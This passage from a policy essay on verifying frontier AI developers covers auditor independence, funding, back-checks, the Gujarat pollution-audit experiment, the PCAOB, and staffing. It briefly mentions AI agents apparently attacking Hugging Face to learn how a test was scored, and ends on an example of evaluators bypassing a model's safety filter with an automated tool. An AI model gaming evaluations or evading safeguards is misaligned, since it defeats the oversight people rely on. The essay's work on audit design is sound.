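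The decision rule matters for corruption as well as for honest error. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of corrupting each of two auditors, and the chances are independent. It will succeed 1% of the time if it needs both approvals and 19% of the time if either one is enough.

Dividing oversight between regulators also has drawbacks. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds, in a related model, that two regulators let a company keep less of the profit it can make from knowing more than they do, but make the overall allocation of resources less efficient than a single regulator would. For AI, the drawbacks would probably include repeated requests for the same records and gaps between the two mandates. A compute auditor and a safety auditor might each assume that the other was checking whether an experiment had improved the model.

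### When the auditor should be a public body

Whether auditors are public or private is a separate question from how many there should be, but the two affect each other. Private auditors usually need competition to stay efficient, while a public body is usually the only one of its kind. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-step test for deciding who should do which audit, based on nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, finance, nuclear power and medical software.

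1. **Criticality.** How uncertain are the risks, how badly could they hurt outsiders, how costly is it to check the company's claims, and how sensitive is the information? The higher these are, the more the audit needs independence, which favours a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. **Efficiency.** Who already has the staff, money, expertise and access, or could build them? This matters more when criticality is low.
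3. **Suitable auditors.** Given the answers, who should develop the audit method, who should collect the evidence and who should judge it?

The third step makes the test more useful than a choice between public and private, because different organisations can do different parts of one audit. For cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, public bodies, private firms and the operators all help develop the methods. Public bodies and the operators collect the evidence, and only public bodies judge it. For radio devices, where a failure does less harm, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body oversees the auditors.

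For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision would mainly handle tests that don't need such access, along with audits of company governance and security. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

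The nine cases show what governments have done, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the regimes worked. The sample is small, and some of the measures are crude, such as counting news search results to gauge public concern about an industry. The association they found between critical risks and public auditing could reflect good design, or politicians' wish to be seen to act after disasters. The test is still a sensible way to split up a declaration. Checking a compute total takes fairly standard skills, so private auditors could do it under one counting rule. Testing whether a model can design a pathogen involves great uncertainty and dangerous information, so the case for a public auditor is much stronger.

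### England's reversal on local audit

England broke up a central audit body and later decided to rebuild much of it. From 1983 the Audit Commission oversaw the audits of councils and other local public bodies. It appointed their auditors, set the fees, wrote the code that auditors followed and monitored the quality of their work. It also employed the staff who did most of the audits, until private firms took over that work in 2012. The government closed the Commission on 31 March 2015, hoping to save money and give local bodies more control.

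Several organisations inherited its functions. A company called Public Sector Audit Appointments appointed auditors and set fees for the bodies that joined its scheme, as nearly all did. The National Audit Office took over the code, the Financial Reporting Council reviewed the largest audits, and professional accounting bodies registered and supervised the firms.

Auditors delivered 87% of their opinions on local bodies' 2017–18 accounts on time. This fell to 57% for 2018–19, 45% for 2019–20 and 9% for 2020–21. By the deadline of 30 September 2023, they had delivered only five of the 467 opinions due on the 2022–23 accounts. Including earlier years, 918 opinions were late. To clear the backlog, the government set legal deadlines, the first in December 2024, for local bodies to publish their accounts even if the audit was unfinished. Auditors then issued hundreds of disclaimers, meaning they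 could not give an opinion.

Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, found that nobody was in charge of it as a whole and recommended a single oversight body. Ministers rejected the recommendation at the time. In December 2024 a new government announced that it would create a Local Audit Office to appoint auditors, manage their contracts, write the audit code and oversee quality.

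The breakup explains at most part of the backlog. The Commission's contracts with audit firms ran until the 2017–18 audits, so the sharp fall in punctuality coincided with the first contracts under the new system. But audit fees had also dropped, and Redmond thought they were at least 25% too low. The government had moved the deadline from September to July. Qualified auditors were scarce, and regulators demanded more work from them after corporate scandals such as the collapse of Carillion, a large construction company. Many councils had cut their finance teams while making more complicated investments. The Covid-19 pandemic then caused further disruption.

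Private firms were already auditing England's councils before 2015, and one company appointed nearly all of them afterwards, so the change that year did not replace one auditor with many. England mainly lost a body that could see the whole system and had the authority to change fees, rules and deadlines together when the system began to fail. Its experience therefore supports central coordination more than a single auditor. This is relevant to plans for AI in which one organisation accredits auditors, another writes the tests and a third receives the reports. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to audit, so a similar backlog may never form. But delay would do more damage, because safety findings go out of date much faster than opinions on council accounts.

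### One store of every developer's secrets

A central verifier that kept copies of its evidence would hold every frontier developer's most sensitive material. This could include model weights, training methods, descriptions of safeguards, unfixed weaknesses, and dangerous answers that models gave in tests about biological weapons. A thief could also compare the companies and see which had the weakest defences.

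Suppose that any store of audit evidence has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, and that there are five developers. With one central store, there is a 2% chance each year that all five lose their secrets together. With five separate auditors, one for each developer, the chance of at least one breach rises to 9.6%, but if breaches are independent, there is almost no chance that all five developers are hit. The expected number of affected developers is 0.1 a year in both cases, but central storage makes leaks rarer and far more damaging when they happen.

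Adding auditors to reduce errors increases the risk of a leak. If three auditors each keep a full copy of one developer's evidence, and each copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 5.9%. In practice the risk would differ between organisations. A central body could afford better protection than a small non-profit, but the most capable foreign intelligence services would have more reason to attack it.

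AI agents might also try to break in, since the attack on Hugging Face was apparently an attempt to learn how a test was scored. A central verifier would hold the questions and scoring rules for every developer's models, so a single leak could make all of those tests useless.

Theft is only one way a central body can fail. Huang and colleagues describe centralised auditors as single points of failure, open to attack and systematic bias. They write about checking a model's step-by-step reasoning, but the same danger applies to checking a developer's declarations. If a central verifier lost its funding or found a serious flaw in its main test, every pending decision could stop.

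One proposal would divide each record into segments, so that no auditor can reconstruct the whole, and combine the votes of many human and automated checkers. Under the assumptions of its model, the vote remains reliable even if 30% of the participants are dishonest. Dividing records could also protect some of the evidence in AI audits, although a safety argument is hard to judge in fragments. The voting system is far from able to settle a costly dispute, because it reached only 72.4% accuracy in tests.

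A simpler precaution is to leave most of the evidence with the developer. METR's team at Anthropic already works on company hardware. A central verifier could do the same and take away only its findings and the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the records it examined. Its files would then be much less valuable to a thief, though a list of unfixed weaknesses would still need strong protection. The law would have to require the developer to keep the original records, because a hash cannot restore a deleted file.

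## Appointing, paying and re-checking the auditor

An auditor can leave every sensitive file on the developer's premises and still depend on the developer for its next contract. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditing laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Better rules on appointment and payment can remove much of the temptation to soften a report, but somebody still has to re-check part of the work to find out whether the auditor got the answer right.

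### Who pays

Under most current proposals, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. AI Frontiers cites the federal FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, and a Connecticut pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. This arrangement is practical because the company that creates the risk pays for the audit and no legislature has to vote for the money. Financial audits work the same way, with some notorious results. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

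Disclosure is the mildest remedy, because it warns readers about a conflict of interest without removing it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before they start work. She points out that the White House Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so a developer could apparently hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. This omission matters even though Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

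Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund instead of choosing and paying their own assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, and assessors would move to another company after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. That should be more than enough, since Brundage and colleagues expect even the most thorough audits to cost several million dollars a year. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment.

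Basing contributions on capital spending could charge too little to a developer that rents its chips and too much to Google, which builds data centres for many purposes besides training models. Charging by compute would avoid this problem, but it would give every developer another reason to understate its compute. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each training run above a threshold, part levy and part insurance premium, and recommends basing it on effective compute, which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms.

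Who controls the fund matters as much as its size. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a harsh report. If the developers also controlled the fund's board, they would choose their auditors collectively instead of individually. A compulsory levy with a board independent of the developers would prevent both problems.

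An auditor paid by the government has no commercial client, but it depends for its budget on politicians, who may want the country's AI companies to do well. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and did not want to impede the industry's growth. An administration with that outlook could weaken a critical auditor by cutting its budget, without disputing its findings. A budget fixed for several years, or income from a levy, would give the auditor some protection.

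### METR's donors

Philanthropy pays for much of the evaluation that exists today. METR accepts no money from AI developers and recently announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. But developers give METR substantial free use of their models for testing. This ties METR to them less than a fee would, though a developer could make METR's work more expensive by withdrawing the free use.

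Donors can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation owns shares in Anthropic. Protos, which reported the allegation without verifying it, cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding is at most 0.8% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says that the foundation holds all the shares and that he does not benefit personally from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Bass says supports METR, has written that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

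None of this shows that a donor influenced a METR report. But a foundation whose wealth rises with a developer's share price has a financial interest in how the developer's audits turn out, even if nobody there sees a draft. Evaluators could publish their donors' holdings in AI companies and limit how much of their income comes from any one donor. These measures would not solve the problem that Koivula and Tlaie see in philanthropy generally, that it is too unpredictable and too small to support regular audits of a whole industry.

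### Insurers as overseers

The AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, opposes letting developers hire their own verifiers and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would be risking their own capital on their assessments. A verifier keeps its fee even if it approves a dangerous model, but an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to examine the developer closely, raise the premium or refuse cover. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that won business by being careless would be risking its own money.

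The main difficulty is that insurers would themselves need someone to verify developers' claims. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked the means of verification they needed to make customers reduce their risks, as well as to price those risks. The CSIS paper describes companies that use AI, and an insurer might get more information from frontier developers, because there are few of them and each policy would be very large. But the insurer would still have to send an auditor to read the logs and test the safeguards, so compulsory insurance would change who appoints the auditor without removing the need for one.

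An insurer also has no financial interest in preventing losses above the policy limit. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a better audit would reduce the yearly probability of that catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The audit would save society $500 million a year in expected losses, but the insurer only $5 million. If the audit cost $10 million a year, an insurer considering only its own money would not pay for it. Insurance is therefore best suited to moderate and fairly frequent harm, while frontier audits are mainly meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

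An employee of a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk is unsure how the business will develop. In a post for the institute, also known as LawAI, the employee asks whether insurers will spread good practice or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers from liability, and says that verification for insurers could turn into box-ticking.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to appoint and pay auditors comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant in the experiment chose and paid a private firm to do its audit.

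The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing an inaccurate report. Even under these strict rules, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

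The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
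- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

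Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. They found 59% of plants above the legal limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, while the auditors had reported 7%.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8% | About 5.4% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
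| Particulate readings that back-checks placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement cannot have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

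The reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it risked little from an honest audit. An accurate report on an AI developer would probably have the same limited effect if nobody penalised the violations it found.

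Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### Which part did the work

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, and their sample was too small to test each part separately. The bonus for accuracy may have had its own effect, because reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main results.

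Back-checks also appear to have had an effect of their own. When a college had recently checked one of an audit firm's plants under the old system, the firm's reports on plants under that system became more accurate, apparently because it realised they could be checked. Higher pay probably did little by itself, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

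The parts also depend on each other, so a government that adopted only the cheapest one should not expect an 80% improvement. Back-checks do less good if plants can still hire an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment does less good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and a central fund achieves little if the plant still chooses who receives the money.

The Gujarat experiment centralised the appointment, payment and re-checking of auditors, but many private firms still did the auditing. Eighteen firms audited the reformed plants in the first year and 27 in the second. The experiment therefore supports having a central body appoint auditors, but it does not support having only one auditor. It also does not test a levy, because the researchers raised the central fund themselves.

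The Gujarat reform is harder to copy for frontier AI. At an industrial plant, an engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later and compare the two readings. Recomputing part of a training run, or rerunning a test under a fixed scoring rule, allows a similar comparison. But assessing a safety case requires judgement, so a bonus for agreeing with the back-checker would reward auditors for guessing the back-checker's opinion.

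AI also has far fewer auditors. If only three are qualified, random assignment gives a developer a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient one. A new auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings like this.

### When leniency stops paying

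An auditor that cares only about money will stay honest if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that somebody detects a lenient report, L is what the auditor then loses and G is what it gains from leniency. Suppose a developer's future business would bring a lenient auditor $2 million in profit, and a central body back-checks 10% of reports. The loss must then exceed $20 million.

| Share of reports back-checked | Chance that a back-check finds the leniency | Loss needed to deter a $2 million gain |
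|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Over $20 million |
| 10% | 50% | Over $40 million |
| 20% | 100% | Over $10 million |
| 20% | 50% | Over $20 million |

Gujarat's old system did not meet this condition despite its severe penalties. The regulator thought the audits were useless and gave them little more than a formal review, so the chance of detection was close to zero.

A loss of $20 million is hard to impose on a small non-profit. If an auditor's assets and future profits come to $5 million, it cannot lose more than that, and a 10% chance of detection deters it only from gains below $500,000. To deter a gain of $2 million, the chance of detection would have to be above 40%. Reducing the gain may be easier. An auditor that a central fund appoints and pays cannot win its next audit by pleasing the developer, and a ban on consulting for the same company would remove another reward for pleasing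 it.

With only five audits a year, back-checking 10% of them would mean checking one audit every two years. A body could instead check part of every audit. If an audit contains 50 findings and the auditor has falsified five, a back-checker who picks five at random has about a 42% chance of catching at least one. The loss the auditor must face to be deterred from a $2 million gain then falls to about $4.7 million. But if the auditor needs to falsify only one decisive finding, the chance of catching it is still 10%. The back-checker should therefore always examine any finding that puts a developer just below a threshold, where the false readings in Gujarat were concentrated, and sample the rest.

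The auditor should face penalties both for approving false declarations and for rejecting true ones. If it could lose $20 million for the first error and nothing for the second, it would have good reason to reject anything doubtful.

### An auditor of auditors

The United States re-checks its financial auditors through the PCAOB, a private non-profit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. The inspectors select some of a firm's audits, partly by risk, and read the files to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion, but they do not repeat the audit. Most of the PCAOB's funding comes from a levy on listed companies.

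In 46% of the audits the inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors look for risky ones. Inspections do seem to make auditors stricter. Because some foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, researchers could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls.

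The PCAOB leaves the original conflict of interest in place, because a listed company's board still chooses the auditor and the company still pays. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified for compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat changed both how auditors are appointed and how their work is re-checked, while the American reform concentrated on re-checking.

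The AI counterpart that Brundage and colleagues propose could open an auditor's files in the same way and check whether the transcripts, logs and interviews support the report. With only a handful of frontier audits each year, it could review them all. California has started by passing one law on standards for IVOs and another that creates a register of evaluators. The public can use the register to see who the auditors are, but someone still has to review their audits.

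An overseer of this kind also needs political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. The provision did not survive in the Senate, and the board was still operating in 2026.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Even an auditor with secure funding relies on the developer's employees to explain records and point out problems. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak thought they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

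Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

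OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had disclosed in their public letter. It added that it does not dismiss people for raising safety concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations.

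Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled. Employers often keep such matters private, and a company with dangerous secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them. But if the researchers' account is accurate, staff could lose their jobs for helping an auditor the company itself had invited.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, but in November it gave METR a narrower assignment than METR had proposed. The effect on other employees is harder to measure. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

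In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes a letter in which the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. With such a rule, the company could punish real leaks and employees would know which conversations were safe. In a compulsory audit, the law or the central body should write the rule, because the developer has an interest in keeping those conversations narrow. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. After the OpenAI case, it would be sensible to give the developer's own employees the same protection.

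### Oversight of the verifier

The body that appoints and re-checks auditors will make mistakes too. It should publish how often it approves false declarations and how often it rejects true ones, but these rates would be uncertain because there are so few developers. If outside reviewers re-examined 20 rulings and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If they re-examined 200 separate findings and found no errors, the upper limit would be about 1.5%. Error rates for individual findings would therefore be more informative to the public than error rates for whole rulings.

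The body also has to define what counts as an error. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often cannot predict how AI systems will behave in the real world (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A verifier could follow its method perfectly and still approve a model that later causes harm. The published record should separate mistakes in applying the standard from cases where the standard was inadequate, because they call for different remedies.

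Duplicate audits are one way to measure the first kind. Two teams examine the same evidence, and neither sees the other's conclusion until both have finished. If each team independently gets 10% of yes-or-no findings wrong, they will disagree on 18% of them, so the disagreement rate can be used to estimate the error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. If the teams tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often and the estimate will be too low.

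Planted errors can reveal shared blind spots. With a developer's consent, the body could insert a false entry into a copy of the training logs and see whether the auditors report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical contract, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. Auditors should know that the body sometimes does this, but not when.

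Back-checkers need to be independent too. In the Gujarat experiment, they came from colleges that never audited the plants being studied, so they were not competing with the auditors for work. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. Rotating the back-checkers would make this harder. The body's staff also need a way to report pressure or altered findings to someone outside it, such as an inspector general.

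Cooling-off periods restrict moves between the body and the auditors it checks. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired, and some from an employee still at the board who hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019. An auditor that knows which reports the body will check can be careful with those and lenient with the rest, so after such a leak the deterrence condition fails however large the penalty is.

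For AI, the rule would have to cover moves from assessor to developer and from developer to assessor. Koivula and Tlaie are concerned about assessors who later join a company they have evaluated, and about those who come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. The body could bar assessors who hold such shares from working on their former employer's declarations until they have sold them. A longer ban on working for any developer would give more protection but would deter many of the few people who can do the work.

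Legislators are poorly placed to decide whether an auditor read a transcript correctly. They can ask why error rates rose, why reports were late and how many staff left to join developers, and they can have a national audit office examine the body's procedures. They should not be able to reopen a ruling on a particular company, or developers would lobby them to do so. Setting the date of the body's review years in advance, and funding the body until then, would make it harder to punish it for an unwelcome finding.

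## Keeping technical expertise in the body

A body that appoints auditors and re-checks their work needs people who would notice if an auditor had run the wrong test. Such people are scarce, and developers can usually pay them more. The body therefore has to decide which experts to employ, which to hire for a single case, and how to retain what they learned on the job once they leave.

### The skills an audit needs

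A full audit of a frontier developer requires at least six kinds of expertise.

| Skill | A typical question | Who has much of the expertise now |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Did the testers try hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability? | Developers, UK AISI, CAISI, METR |
| Biology | Would the model's answers help someone working in a laboratory? | Universities, defence laboratories, SecureBio |
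| Chemistry | Would the model's advice work in practice or only on paper? | Chemical companies, defence laboratories |
| Cybersecurity | Could a thief copy the model's weights? | Security companies, intelligence agencies, UK AISI |
| Chips and data centres | Is 25% utilisation plausible for this training run? | Chip makers, cloud providers, developers |
| Organisational audit | Did managers follow the company's release procedure? | Accounting and law firms |

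No current evaluator has all the skills on this list. These skills belong to professions that rarely work together, and most private evaluators began as small groups with one speciality. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on biological and chemical weapons, but lacks access to models, the newest testing methods and the developers' talent. Agencies would also need clearances and data-sharing arrangements before their weapons experts could help test a model.

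UK AISI probably comes closest to having the expertise this body would need. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes its staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. It can also turn to partners such as the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. But the research areas it describes on its website do not include measuring training compute or auditing a company's management.

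Specialists can also miss problems that involve more than one field. A security firm might confirm that nobody can steal a model's weights, and an AI evaluator might confirm that the model behaves well, while neither checks whether an attacker could corrupt the training data. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the results of security assessments even when the developer has hired another firm to do them.

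### Staff, money and pay

Britain's AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (about $88 million) a year in funding. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the funding gap at almost six to one, because it counts a temporary loan that raises CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year. It also says that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. The reports that OpenAI released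 with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. These are only two reports, and CAISI may have told the companies or the government about problems that the reports left out.

CAISI may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had 93 positions in its entire AI programme in fiscal 2026 and asked for 34 more, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

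Money will not help much if experienced people keep leaving. CAISI has lost staff and repeatedly changed directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head.

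The EU's AI Office employed more than 125 people in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. They also administer the rest of the AI Act, so the total is a poor guide to how many could check a safety test. On the private side, the head of Fathom told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best-funded, has recent funding commitments of about seven times the yearly appropriation of the US government's CAISI.

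The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has dealt with the pay problem by adding a technical allowance to civil service salaries. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* listed a usual pay range of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the allowance almost doubles a base salary of £74,605. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government service.

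Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body could need up to a dozen auditors to test a model for a single threat. Testing a model for five threats could occupy 60 people, and testing three such models released in the same month could occupy 180. They estimate that the body would need hundreds of staff in total, based on scaling the workforces of other regulators to the size of the AI industry in 2024. They acknowledge that this method is crude. Scaling from the 40 people who audit cybersecurity at American nuclear plants gives 1,250 to 2,000 staff, while scaling from the 1,800 who audit aircraft safety gives 600 to 900.

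A shortage of staff can make a legal duty meaningless. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before each release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers could then release models without a completed evaluation whenever CAISI lacked the staff to finish in time.

### Four ways to staff the body

The body could employ everyone it needs, keep a small core that commissions specialists, hire a consortium under a lead auditor, or borrow staff from developers.

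| Design | Knowledge that stays in the body | Who can challenge a specialist | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full in-house staff | Almost everything, as long as staff stay | Colleagues, and outsiders if the body publishes its work | Staff may defend the body's earlier methods and rulings |
| Small core that commissions specialists | The standard, the evidence and the reasons for each ruling | Core staff and a second team of specialists | Specialists may also want work from developers |
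| Consortium with a lead auditor | The report, and any files that the contract secures | The lead auditor | Members may avoid criticising partners they want to work with again |
| Secondment from developers | Little, once the secondees return to their companies | Few people, because the secondees know the systems best | Secondees judge their own employer or its rivals |

A body that employs all its own experts learns the most from each case. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. But some specialists would rarely be needed, and a chemist who saw two relevant cases a year would soon fall behind colleagues at a working laboratory. Outsiders also cannot challenge in-house assessments that are not published. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing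 its model assessments, so other researchers cannot check the later ones for mistakes.

A consortium could form quickly from existing firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that a large professional services firm could work with specialised AI evaluators. But the lead auditor might become a "front" for a subcontractor that does all the work, and would be unable to question the subcontractor's findings. Even a competent consortium takes most of its experience with it when the contract ends. If another consortium wins the next contract, it has to start from the previous one's report.

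Secondees from developers bring the most current knowledge, because they know their employer's systems and the latest methods. They also have the most serious conflict of interest, because their next promotion depends on the company. Former employees have a weaker conflict, though still owning shares in the company makes it stronger. Excluding them all would deprive the body of valuable expertise. UK AISI's chief scientist, research director and chief technology officer, for example, include former leaders of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving people who have recently left a developer a narrow technical task instead of letting them lead an audit. For instance, someone who had recently left OpenAI could explain how its training logs work, while someone else decided whether the logs were complete.

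Personal ties are hard to avoid under any of these designs. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered the people they assess.

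A small core staff that commissions specialists seems the best compromise for a central verifier. The core would need its own experts, because contract managers could not tell a good report from a bad one. With two experts in each of the six skills, the body would keep its knowledge of a subject if one of them left. At UK AISI's highest advertised rate, those twelve salaries would cost £1.74 million a year before pensions. The commissioned specialists and the computing would cost far more.

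### A biological-risk claim and two specialist teams

Suppose a developer declares that its new model gives beginners no significant help in producing a dangerous pathogen. The body's core staff commission two teams to check this claim. Neither team has done recent business with the developer, and neither sees the other's work until both have reported.

A team of biologists runs a trial with 60 people who have basic laboratory training. Half can use the model and the other half only the internet, and all attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills. Twelve of the 30 with the model succeed, compared with nine of the 30 without it. The biologists report no clear benefit from the model.

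A team of AI evaluators attacks the model's safeguards with an automated tool. In 200 attempts, the team obtains 18 answers that the filter should have blocked, and it reports that the developer's claim is false.

The core staff first compare what the teams tested. Both teams used the same version of the model with its filter on, but the people in the trial had no tool for getting past the filter, so the reports concern different users. A beginner working alone might get little help, while one who had downloaded an attack tool might get more.

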